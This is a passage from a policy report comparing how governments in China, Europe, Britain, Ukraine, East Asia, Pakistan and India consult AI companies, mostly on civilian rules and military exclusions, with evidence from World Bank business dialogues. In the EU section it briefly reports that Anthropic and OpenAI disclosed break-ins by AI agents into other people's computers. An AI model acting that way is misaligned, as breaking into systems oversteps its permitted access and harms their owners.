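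The GAO withheld its prompts and did not identify the platforms in its detailed findings. It also published the companies' replies, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare platforms. CAISSI could release the same kind of summary a month after each launch, with the developer's reply attached. CAISSI's assessment of Kimi K3 already included a chart comparing the model's success at writing exploits with that of other models.

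## How do China, Europe and other AI powers consult companies?

China publishes drafts of its main AI rules and often softens them after companies object. Outsiders can therefore trace the effect of consultation there more easily than with the American review framework of 2026, which the White House kept private. But the Chinese rules that companies have helped to change don't cover the armed forces, and neither do the main AI laws in Europe and South Korea. The systems can be compared by who convenes the talks, whether the public can see them, whether they changed a rule, and whether the rule covers military use.

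### China's generative AI rules, before and after

Chinese AI rules are less top-down than many foreigners assume. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that Xi Jinping and other leaders gave broad guidance, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies shaped the rules. When regulators began worrying about deepfakes, companies persuaded them to use the blander term "deep synthesis". The new term did not narrow the rule that followed, which covers most generated text, images and sound.

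China's 2023 regulation on generative AI is the clearest test of consultation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final version in July. Both texts are available in English, the draft as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and the final version as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

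| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and offering services to the public | Only services offered to the public |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to make it more so |
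| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Act promptly, for example by removing it and retraining, and report it |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban dropped, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that no other law covers | None, but officials can suspend the service |
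| Political content | Must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Same, with added bans on endangering national security and damaging the national image |

Most of the changes help companies. The regulators also added articles that encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power and public data. They did not loosen political control, and in the final text they added a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

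#### Did companies cause the changes?

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that regulators had substantially revised the draft in response to public feedback. Sun and Zeng are more cautious in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They write that several changes appear to reflect the views of companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, as well as legal experts and research institutes tied to the industry ministry. They inferred this partly from what companies and experts said publicly about the draft.

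The security assessment requirement is the best example of a change that can be linked to a comment. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reports that seven Chinese scholars proposed applying the requirement only to services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people. The final text does almost exactly that. But the proposal came from scholars, so companies may have benefited from the change without influencing it.

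There is stronger evidence that companies influenced the changes on accuracy. Industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether anyone could guarantee the truth of training data that developers collect from the open internet or generate with other models. Outsiders could check that objection, and the regulators' new wording addresses it. Like the Wassenaar amendment on intrusion software, this change looks mostly like a correction. Deleting the ban on profiling looks more like a concession, because it gives companies more freedom and weakens protection for their users, although companies must still follow China's privacy law.

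Other officials may also deserve some of the credit. The internet regulator wrote the draft alone, but other agencies joined it for the final version, including the science and industry ministries, whose job is to promote technology. The regulator approved its own version on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and the other agencies may have asked for changes in the seven weeks before publication. Winning over the industry ministry may have been as useful to a company as commenting on the draft.

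Lawyers who had criticised the draft also saw some of their complaints reflected in the final text. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*, had objected that the draft put nearly all the responsibility on providers. The final text requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, which lets providers pass on some of the risk.

None of this affected military use. The regulation covers only services offered to the public, and the final text exempts internal use of generative AI by companies, universities and similar bodies. Neither the draft nor the final text mentions the armed forces. Sun and Zeng think the draft's Chinese wording already limited it to services offered to the public. If so, it never covered models built for the army.

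#### Later rules

The same pattern continued on 27 December 2025, when the internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality, and took comments for about a month. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, predicted that companies would resist a clause requiring them to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations. Under the standard then in force, companies could use this data by default as long as users could reach the opt-out within four clicks. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* dates the final rules to 10 April 2026. They apply only to services that provide sustained emotional interaction, and exclude customer service bots and productivity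 tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026).

Ding also notes that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. He uses this case to argue that Chinese companies have their own interests and defend them.

Regulators may also soften rules repeatedly because they start with drafts stricter than they want, expecting companies to push back. Comparing a draft with the final rules would then overstate the companies' influence. Nobody can rule this out without seeing what officials wrote to each other before the draft appeared.

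### Companies in China's standards bodies

Chinese regulations often impose vague duties, such as taking "effective measures", and leave the details to technical standards. Companies have more influence over the standards because their engineers help write them.

In December 2024 China's industry ministry set up an AI standards committee with 41 members, including staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026) reports that by April 2026 more than 1,000 organisations had joined the committee and its eight working groups, which had issued 23 standards and were researching or proposing 261 more.

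A separate cybersecurity committee wrote the safety standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 41 organisations that drafted the standard. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities, research institutes and state bodies, one of which belongs to the police ministry. No consumer or civil liberties group is on the list.

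The standard turns general duties into numerical thresholds. A provider must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of a sample of the model's output must be free of 31 kinds of risk. Inspectors can check these figures, and companies know when they have met them.

The text that companies helped draft became looser in some ways and more detailed in others. According to Ding, earlier versions required providers to keep a blacklist of data sources, but this requirement was dropped. CSET notes that the final version has much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, including procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models so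 quickly.

### What military-civil fusion asks of companies

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of joining its defence and civilian sectors so that the armed forces can use civilian technology, money and skills. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 2007, under President Hu Jintao, and it later became central to Xi's defence plans. The government asks civilian companies to develop dual-use technology and compete for defence contracts, and asks the armed forces to remove obstacles that keep newcomers out. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

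McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. They examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did. However, 11 of the top 15 suppliers were traditional ones, either state-owned firms or defence-linked research institutions.

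These contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, whereas the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers were worth up to $200 million each. But the Chinese data leaves out classified purchases, so it might miss a large deal with a leading developer. Some of the companies may also have undisclosed ties to the state.

The army also communicates with companies through published requests, which describe in unusual detail the sensitive systems it wants, including facial and gait recognition and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* suggests that the army is so specific because it wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. Bidders can see what the army wants to buy, but the notices are not an invitation to discuss limits on how the systems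 are used.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chinese developers ever ask the army for such limits. Companies have successfully opposed civilian regulators, as Ding's examples show, but refusing the armed forces would be riskier, particularly because the law obliges companies to help state security organs on request. If a Chinese developer had a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the public would probably never hear about it.

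China's openness about small contracts also affects the United States. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the newer suppliers and research institutions were not under US sanctions. An American official who reads the contract notices might reasonably conclude that any Chinese AI firm could be a military supplier, and restrict them all.

### China's export proposal of October 2026

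China's latest consultation is on a rule that was already partly in force. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of export bans and restrictions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover the core technology of models that rank among the world's top ten, or that have at least 2 trillion parameters and are trained on "important data". Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the size threshold, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

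The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. These exceptions are important to Chinese developers because many of them win foreign customers by releasing their models openly.

Companies had a month to comment, but they had to begin registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no earlier revision of the list had required this. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. If so, the registrations may be more useful to officials than the comments, because they show what companies are exporting.

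A month later the United States similarly put its new rule on chips and rented computing power into effect before companies could comment. Both governments seemed to worry that companies would rush to export during a consultation. The drawback is that companies object after they have started to bear the cost, when officials have less reason to listen.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

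The European Commission's AI Office convened the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including model developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

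Developers of large models also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. They said civil society participants mostly had only large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote on other people's. Organisations representing authors, musicians and other copyright holders said the final text ignored their main concerns.

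Separate workshops can be reasonable, because only a developer knows whether it could run a particular test in the weeks before a launch, and it may not want to explain this in front of its competitors. But nobody else in the process could respond to what the developers said there. Publishing a summary of each workshop, with trade secrets removed, would have fixed much of this.

Some changes between the drafts would have pleased companies. The second draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, while the third listed it as a risk for them to consider. The drafts do not show whose comment prompted the change, and some experts also thought that the code should concentrate on catastrophic risks.

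Companies did not get everything they wanted, either. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code.

#### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company supplies them. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a better framework for AI in war.

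The word "exclusively" keeps many products partly within the Act. A targeting system that a company sells only to armies is outside it, but if a police force later uses the system, the Act applies to that use. If a developer sells a general-purpose model to both law firms and an army, the Act covers the civilian uses and the developer must meet the duties that apply to the model, but the Act does not regulate how the army uses it.

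The code's safety chapter covers models that could help attackers with cyber operations or chemical and biological weapons. European officials and companies have therefore discussed at length how a criminal or a hostile state might misuse a model, but they had no reason in this process to discuss how Europe's own armed forces should use one.

The EU leaves military AI to national governments, which deal with companies mostly as customers. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the French case. France created a defence AI agency in 2024 and has since made a framework agreement with Mistral for models, software and services. The work starts with maritime surveillance and is due to expand into intelligence and cyber operations. Grantland and colleagues warn of over-reliance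 on AI advice where France has not clearly specified standards for testing and oversight. Mistral helped to shape a public code for its civilian models, but the public knows little about the terms on which it supplies the army.

#### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission has moved from consulting AI companies to enforcing rules on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, because both had disclosed break-ins by AI agents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

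The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers think this means the Commission has no power over the incidents. That would be awkward, since the code asks developers to assess and reduce serious risks during development too.

The inquiries also test how well officials and companies can keep talking while officials enforce the rules. Officials would be negligent to ignore AI agents that break into other people's computers, but fines could discourage companies from disclosing such incidents. The Commission could reduce this problem by imposing much smaller penalties on companies that disclose incidents promptly and fully, and heavy penalties on those that conceal them.

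### The United Kingdom

Britain consults companies on dangerous models through the AI Security Institute. The institute cannot demand access to models, so it could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic left it out. Its tests have led companies to change their products, as when OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in 2025, but have not changed the rules. The tests examine what criminals and hostile states could do with a model, and do not set terms for Britain's armed forces.

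Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on "dependable" AI, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it is specifically about military AI. It binds the ministry and armed forces, and affects suppliers mainly through their contracts. For example, a supplier may have to provide evidence of how it tested a system because an official needs that evidence to approve it.

Suppliers had less visible influence on the directive than companies had on the EU code. The ministry based the directive on a 2022 policy about safe and responsible AI, which it prepared with advice from a panel of outside experts from industry, universities and civil society. The panel could only advise, and in December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to publish the panel's agendas and minutes and to widen its role. The ministry did not offer the public a draft directive to comment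 on, so readers cannot compare a draft with the final text, as they can in China.

Grantland and colleagues make a related criticism of the ministry's 2022 defence AI strategy. They found that much of it described future actions, especially on accountability and involving outsiders, and that it was unclear who was responsible for what. This makes it hard for a supplier that cannot meet a rule to know which official to talk to.

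### Ukraine

Ukraine has the closest contact between soldiers and AI developers of any country in this section, because it is at war. In April 2023 its digital ministry, defence ministry and other state bodies launched Brave1, which connects makers of drones, software and other military technology with the armed forces. Military experts assess companies' products, and promising ones can get grants and trials. Soldiers can also order equipment on Brave1's online market with points that their units earn for confirmed strikes, so companies soon find out which products work.

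Grantland and colleagues report that Russian officials have admitted to being 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in using drone-based command systems. This is weak evidence that Brave1 in particular helped Ukraine, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to say they are behind. But rapid feedback from the front very probably helped.

The exchange works much better for improving weapons than for setting limits on them. Units earn points for hitting targets, so the points give manufacturers no information about strikes that soldiers rightly called off. A public body could use the same channel to collect cases in which software misidentified a target. Units and developers presumably already share some of this information informally.

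Ukraine chose to regulate civilian AI lightly during the war. A government roadmap in 2023 and a white paper in 2024 proposed first giving companies guidance, voluntary codes and help with assessing risks. A law modelled on the EU's AI Act would follow, since Ukraine wants to join the EU. The plan does not cover military AI. Fourteen Ukrainian technology companies signed a voluntary code of conduct in late 2024. A country under attack has good reasons not to burden its few AI companies, but by the time a law is passed, those companies will have formed habits over several years that it may have to change.

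### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect on 22 January 2026, exempts AI used solely for national defence or national security. The law left many details to a decree, and the science ministry published a draft for about 40 days of comment in November and December 2025. Companies, especially start-ups, said they had too little time to prepare. They won a promise from the ministry not to impose fines for at least the first year, but their duties did not change. The consultation did not affect the exemption, which the National Assembly had already put into the law.

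In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials sort each project by risk, and high-risk projects go through legal, policy and technical reviews. The ministry will not develop a weapon that can kill without any human involvement. Reviewers need information from the contractor to judge a system, so the guidelines give companies and officials a regular reason to discuss safety. But those discussions concern individual projects and are usually confidential.

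### The systems compared

| System | Who convenes | Can the public see it? | Did it change a rule? | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI regulation | Internet regulator, later with six other agencies | Both texts, but not the full comments | Yes, substantially | No |
| China, AI safety standard | National cybersecurity committee | Drafts, final text and list of drafters | Yes, in both directions | No |
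| EU, code of practice | Commission's AI Office, with independent chairs | Drafts, but not the developers' workshops | Yes, though often unclear at whose request | No |
| UK, model testing | AI Security Institute | Selected results | No, but it changed products | Misuse by attackers only |
| UK, defence AI directive | Ministry of Defence | Final text | Unknown | Yes |
| Ukraine, Brave1 | Digital and defence ministries, among others | Partly | Unclear, but it changes weapons | Yes |
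| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Draft decree | Yes, a delay in fines | No |
| Japan, defence AI guidelines | Defence ministry | Final text | Unknown | Yes |

The columns on visibility and military use are closely related, because the public generally sees at most the final text of a rule that covers the armed forces. An "unknown" may therefore mean years of frank discussion with suppliers or none at all, so readers cannot use the table to rank these governments by how well they consult on military AI. A visible change to a draft also doesn't prove that companies had more influence in China than in Britain, because drafts can be compared only where a government publishes them.

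## Why is dialogue harder where coordination and trust are weak?

Dialogue works only if officials can keep their promises and companies do not expect to suffer for answering honestly. Many states do not meet one or both of these conditions. China, the European Union and Britain each have an office that can gather views on AI rules and act on some of them. Elsewhere, the office in charge may have no engineers, no authority over the armed forces, or no company willing to be frank with it.

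### How the obstacles block talks

A government might want makers of software that finds targets in drone footage to report every time the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

If ministries have no shared position, AI companies will get several answers to the same question. For example, the technology ministry may want the reports so that it can write better standards, while the defence ministry wants to classify them and the commerce ministry worries that they will hurt exports. A company can wait for the three to agree, or it can approach the friendliest one and treat its answer as the government's. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated in 2025. Many participating states regretted the lack of coordination between their own agencies and called it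 a key obstacle to playing a larger part in international talks.

A military that dominates technology policy causes a different problem. The government may have one clear position, but the civilian ministry that runs the consultation cannot commit the armed forces to anything. Companies could spend months improving a draft that will never apply to their main customer. They soon learn to go straight to the armed forces, whose officers want to discuss purchases, and the talks about rules lose their best-informed participants.

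Officials without technical staff cannot tell whether a company's objection is real or just convenient. If a company says it cannot detect its software's mistakes because nobody checks the footage afterwards, an engineer would ask whether it could check a sample. An official with no engineer to consult has to take the company's word or ignore it. Governments with skilled employees can still be short of staff. The World Bank Group's *Public-Private Dialogue in Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* (2014) describes government employees in the West Bank as capable and fairly well educated, but too few, and paid poorly and irregularly.

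Commitments can end when the officials who made them leave. Honesty benefits participants in repeated talks only if another round is likely enough, and a company that has dealt with three ministers in four years has good reason to doubt that there will be one. In Nepal, one respected official was responsible for nearly all the early achievements of a World Bank dialogue, and the project fell into crisis when he left. Hetherington (2016), in *Public–Private Dialogue Interventions in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review for Britain's aid ministry, notes that elections can also make medium-term promises less credible. He reports that courts and limits on state power matter more to dialogue than elections do.

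Firms may also fear the government itself. Hetherington quotes a warning that companies in such states can never entirely rule out "outright predation". If a drone firm admits how its software fails, the ministry could use the admission to cancel its contract, a corrupt official could sell the information, and a better-connected competitor could take the business. A confidentiality agreement alone will not reassure a firm that expects to lose its property. Independent courts help protect firms against seizure, secure handling of documents against leaks, and equal access to officials against favouritism.

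Governments may have hardly any companies to consult. If only two local firms make the software, officials have little chance of finding a supplier whose interests differ. A foreign supplier may have only a sales office in the country, and its own government may limit what it can disclose. Afina found that most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad. A small buyer can ask a large developer to change its model but has little to offer in return.

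### What the World Bank's dialogues achieved

Most of the evidence on dialogue where coordination and trust are weak comes from business regulation. The World Bank Group has sponsored dialogues between officials and companies since the late 1990s, first in South-East Asia and later in Africa and elsewhere.

By 2009, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, had set up forums for governments and companies in 21 countries. Typically, a board met about every six months, working groups handled the details, and a secretariat provided research and logistics. In some countries the companies met on their own first to agree a common position. A national programme usually cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

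In the other design, which the World Bank began using in 2002, a small group of business leaders met with the country's president. These councils were good at speeding up existing proposals, but they depended on the president's interest and on ministers staying in office. According to Hetherington, the Ugandan council had wide-ranging success, while the Ghanaian one struggled badly. The World Bank concluded in its own review that no single type of dialogue had proved the most effective.

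A count of reforms gives a shorter form the same weight as a new bankruptcy law. Sisombat (2013), in *Establishing effective state-business relations and measuring impact on governance & competitiveness*, a World Bank presentation, counts more than 400 reforms and gives a "conservative estimate" of $500 million in savings for companies. CIPE cites an initiative in post-war Bosnia that produced 50 reforms in 150 days. But Bosnia had an internationally appointed High Representative who could impose laws, so companies there had less need to trust local politicians.

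The value of these reforms compared with their cost varies enormously:

| Programme | Benefit per dollar the donor spent | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Three forums in South-East Asia | $290 | World Bank |
| Ethiopia | $16 to $31 | Hetherington, from World Bank figures |
| Nigeria, a British-funded programme | $9.50 | The programme itself |
| Liberia | $2.60 to $5.20 | Hetherington, from World Bank figures |

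For Ethiopia, Hetherington divided $25 million in reported savings by eight years of typical costs, which total $0.8 million to $1.6 million. These ratios leave out what governments and companies spent on the talks. If Liberian officials and firms together spent twice as much as the donor, the total cost would triple and the Liberian range would fall to about $0.90 to $1.70 in savings per dollar spent. At the lower end, the dialogue would have cost more than it saved.

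Attributing results to a dialogue is also difficult because donors often run it alongside other projects, such as one to simplify customs. If a customs reform needed both the dialogue and the project, donors can credit each with the whole saving.

#### How far to trust the World Bank's own evaluations

The World Bank has a stake in these numbers because it sponsored the dialogues. It calls Toland's (2009) review of its forums independent, but it commissioned that review with the IFC. The 2014 study of fragile states surveyed 27 of the group's own staff and interviewed 13 people, but did not survey the companies or officials those staff worked with. Outside reviewers also rely partly on the same material. DFID's *Reference Library on PPD*, a British government collection of evidence, drew on searches of the World Bank's online library and the public-private dialogue website that the group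 helped to build.

The selection of cases probably also makes the results look better than they are. The $290 figure comes from three highly successful programmes. Hetherington thinks the African forums with usable data were probably among the better ones, because the World Bank had so much trouble getting information about the rest.

Still, the World Bank's evaluators conceded that results had been much harder to achieve in Africa than in Asia, and that they could not get enough information about most of the presidential councils to judge them. They scored Benin's council 5.58 out of 10 in 2013, with only 2.78 for outputs, the lowest of the twelve scores. These admissions are more believable than the totals because they did not help the Bank, and they suggest that talks are much easier to organise than to turn into results.

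Academic research is more independent but less specific. Hetherington cites a study of 19 African countries from 1970 to 2004 which found that good relations between state and business contributed to economic growth. But regular dialogue is only one of four parts of the study's index, which also includes competition law. A separate study of seven African countries found that firms in business associations were 25% to 35% more productive. This may be partly because better-run firms are more likely to join.

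#### Fragile states

Staff who had worked in fragile states said weak institutions, both in government and among companies, were the greatest obstacle to their projects. Everything also took longer than planned. In Nepal, they expected initial research and workshops to take two weeks, but these took about two years.

South Sudan had no organisation that could speak for companies, and many people there saw foreign businesses as colonisers. The World Bank team had to help create a chamber of commerce before talks could start, and it also helped officials write the invitations. The country fell into civil war in December 2013, weeks before the survey began. Some staff valued dialogue partly as a way to build peace, but according to the study, this benefit is difficult to capture.

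None of these dialogues was about weapons. They dealt with matters such as filling potholes and shortening forms, which involve no military secrets and where anyone can see whether the work was done. If talks on such matters often stall, officials should expect talks on targeting software to be harder.

### Pakistan

Neither Pakistan nor India was on the World Bank's 2014 list of fragile and conflict-affected states. Both have established civil services and large software industries, so they are examples of states where the main difficulty is the separation between civilian policy and the armed forces.

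Pakistan's cabinet approved the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) at the end of July 2025. The committee that worked on it included officials from the technology, planning and foreign ministries, university researchers, and a representative of P@SHA, the software companies' association. Its chair came from the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, a think tank that works on security. The published member list includes nobody from the defence ministry or the armed forces.

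#### What startups, lawyers and rights groups said

In June 2025, before the cabinet approved the policy, a Pakistani non-profit called the Institute for Research, Advocacy and Development brought together AI startups, technology companies and lawyers. Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that participants complained of missing laws, too few skilled people, poor infrastructure and a lack of funding. One startup said that most Pakistani data is in outdated offline records, which makes it hard to train local models. Participants asked for clear rules on data and ownership, and for "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The final policy includes sandboxes, but they were already a standard idea in technology policy, so this doesn't prove the meeting had any influence.

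The same institute held a second meeting in August, after the policy was final. Participants said the policy's promises on privacy and security were vague, and that smaller institutions could lose out. A representative of the think tank Tabadlab argued that the country's problem was using technology, not building it. Dawn's reports of the two meetings do not mention military use.

The rights group Digital Rights Foundation was harsher in its paper *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), which said the government had left civil society out of the core consultation and had not disclosed whom it consulted, how often, or what it changed as a result. The first point about disclosure is slightly unfair, because the government's policy names most of the drafting committee. But the policy does not name the other people consulted or explain what they changed, so outsiders cannot tell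 whether the software association's seat mattered.

Nobody seems to have reconciled the contributions to the text, either. It sets a target of at least 20 companies benefiting from sandboxes by 2027, but three pages later the target is at least 50. It puts a new AI Directorate under a data protection commission, although, as the Digital Rights Foundation pointed out, parliament had not yet passed the data protection bill. A company with a question about the rules would have had trouble finding the office responsible.

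#### What the policy says about security

The policy treats security mainly as protection for computers and data. It calls for software that detects cyberattacks, shared warnings about threats, and strict controls on who can use AI systems. It also calls for human oversight of critical AI operations and a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use.

Pakistan's AI policy does not mention weapons, targeting or military intelligence. It mentions security agencies only as an example of organisations whose use of open-source AI the government should audit. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not explicitly exclude military systems, so read literally, its public register would have to include the army's AI systems. Almost certainly nobody intended this, and a defence official on the committee would probably have noticed it.

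The AI Council that oversees the policy has the same gap, with no listed seat for the defence, interior or foreign ministry, or for the armed forces. The technology minister chairs it, and its members include senior civil servants from three ministries, the top official of each province, and one expert each from academia, industry, civil society and citizen groups.

#### The military's own channels

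Pakistan's armed forces have their own technology bodies. The Pakistan Air Force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. The air force also leads the National Aerospace Science and Technology Park, where private companies work alongside it. The army chief sits on the top committee of the Special Investment Facilitation Council, which was set up in 2023 to attract investment in fields including information technology and defence production. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 made the army chief the head of all the armed forces.

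A startup that wants to sell AI to the military can approach it directly, without involving the civilian AI Council. The startup may well discuss safety with the military, for instance when a drone keeps losing its target in bad weather. But those talks are about a product, and outsiders cannot find out whether they have ever led to a limit on its use.

#### The Islamabad declaration

In February 2026, after a week of public events on AI, Pakistan's government adopted the Islamabad AI Declaration. PPI News Agency's *Pakistan Establishes Its Sovereign AI Position* (2026), a government press release, lists its nine principles. They include human accountability in "all decisions of public consequence", systems that auditors can check, an economy led by private companies, and coordination across government to avoid depending on particular suppliers. None refers to military use, though the accountability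 principle could plausibly cover an air strike.

The declaration's most practical effect may be on coordination. The prime minister told the Pakistan Digital Authority, which the release describes as the national authority for AI governance, to enforce a supervisory framework. Companies now have a clearer point of contact, though this is the second arrangement in seven months. ARY News' *Pakistan announces national AI initiative* (2026) reported that the technology minister said in January the government wanted to "move beyond dialogue and towards adoption". The government's critics, however, were asking for more dialogue.

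Pakistan's government has been slow to fund AI. It planned an AI programme worth 283 billion rupees but proposed 185 million for the first year, less than a tenth of one per cent, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026). In late October a minister still described the programme as "upcoming", in Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026). Programmes often spend little in their first year, but a company deciding how much effort to put into consultation will notice the slow start.

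Pakistan also depends heavily on foreign technology. In *The High Stakes of Pakistan's Push for AI Sovereignty*, Umer (2026) says the country has one data centre designed for AI, with roughly 3,000 specialised chips. He worries that a foreign provider would know more than Pakistan does about how Pakistan uses the provider's models, and might cut off service in a crisis. The risk of being cut off is real, but how much a provider can see depends on where the model runs. For example, Anthropic could not see what the US military asked Claude on classified networks. A Pakistani ministry could ask for a similar arrangement, though it would have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

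### India

India's civilian consultation was easier to follow. The technology ministry published a report on AI governance for comment in January 2025 and received about 2,500 submissions. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, then prepared the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released that November. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and propose a group of senior officials, advised by a committee of experts, to coordinate policy between ministries. They list threats to national security among AI's risks but set no rules for the armed forces.

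India has a separate framework for military AI, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). The Chief of Defence Staff, the country's most senior officer, launched it in October 2024. It sets out five principles (reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy) and gives developers and evaluators guidelines for testing systems against them. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, a government research body, wrote it, apparently without publishing a draft for outside comment.

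The framework still gives companies something definite to discuss. For example, if an evaluator asks a startup to show that its software is robust, the startup can answer that the test images include no fog or dust. However, the framework is about whether a system works as intended, so a system could pass every test and still be one that many people would not want an army to use.

Indian startups reach the armed forces mainly through Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a defence ministry programme that began in 2018. The army, navy and air force publish problems they want solved, and startups compete for grants to build prototypes. India also asked industry for advice on military AI early. In 2018 a task force led by the chairman of Tata Sons, one of the country's largest business groups, recommended how the armed forces should adopt it. The defence ministry then created a Defence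 AI Council, led by the minister, and an agency to run projects.

India's consultation therefore covers military use more clearly than Pakistan's, but it mostly aims to help the armed forces obtain AI and check that it works. Startups are unlikely to press for limits on military AI. For many of them the defence ministry is the only possible buyer, and a small firm that argues for limits may not get another grant. Larger firms could raise the subject with less risk, but they also have more to sell.

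### What the May 2025 fighting changed

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Four days of fighting followed, in which both sides used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier conflicts. The fighting ended after a phone call between the two countries' directors of military operations.

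The fighting increased demand for the technology. Pakistan raised its defence budget by about 20% the next month, and the Indian army signed emergency contracts for drones and counter-drone defences. The fighting had no visible effect on who could take part in consultations about military AI. Pakistan published its AI policy less than three months after the fighting, and India published its AI guidelines six months after it. Neither document set limits on military use.

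Weak trust probably makes it harder for governments and companies to be frank. After a war, a record of when a drone's software failed is useful to the enemy, so a government has a stronger reason to keep it from researchers and even from other suppliers. A company that proposes a human check on targeting can also expect to be told that the other side will not have one.

On 15 May India withdrew the security clearance of Çelebi, a Turkish company that handled baggage and cargo at Indian airports, after Turkey supported Pakistan. Çelebi challenged the decision in court and lost. The government gave its reasons to the judge in a sealed envelope. Çelebi doesn't make AI, and India may have had good grounds, but a foreign AI developer will conclude that it could suddenly lose its Indian business because of its own government's foreign policy, and that it might never be told why.

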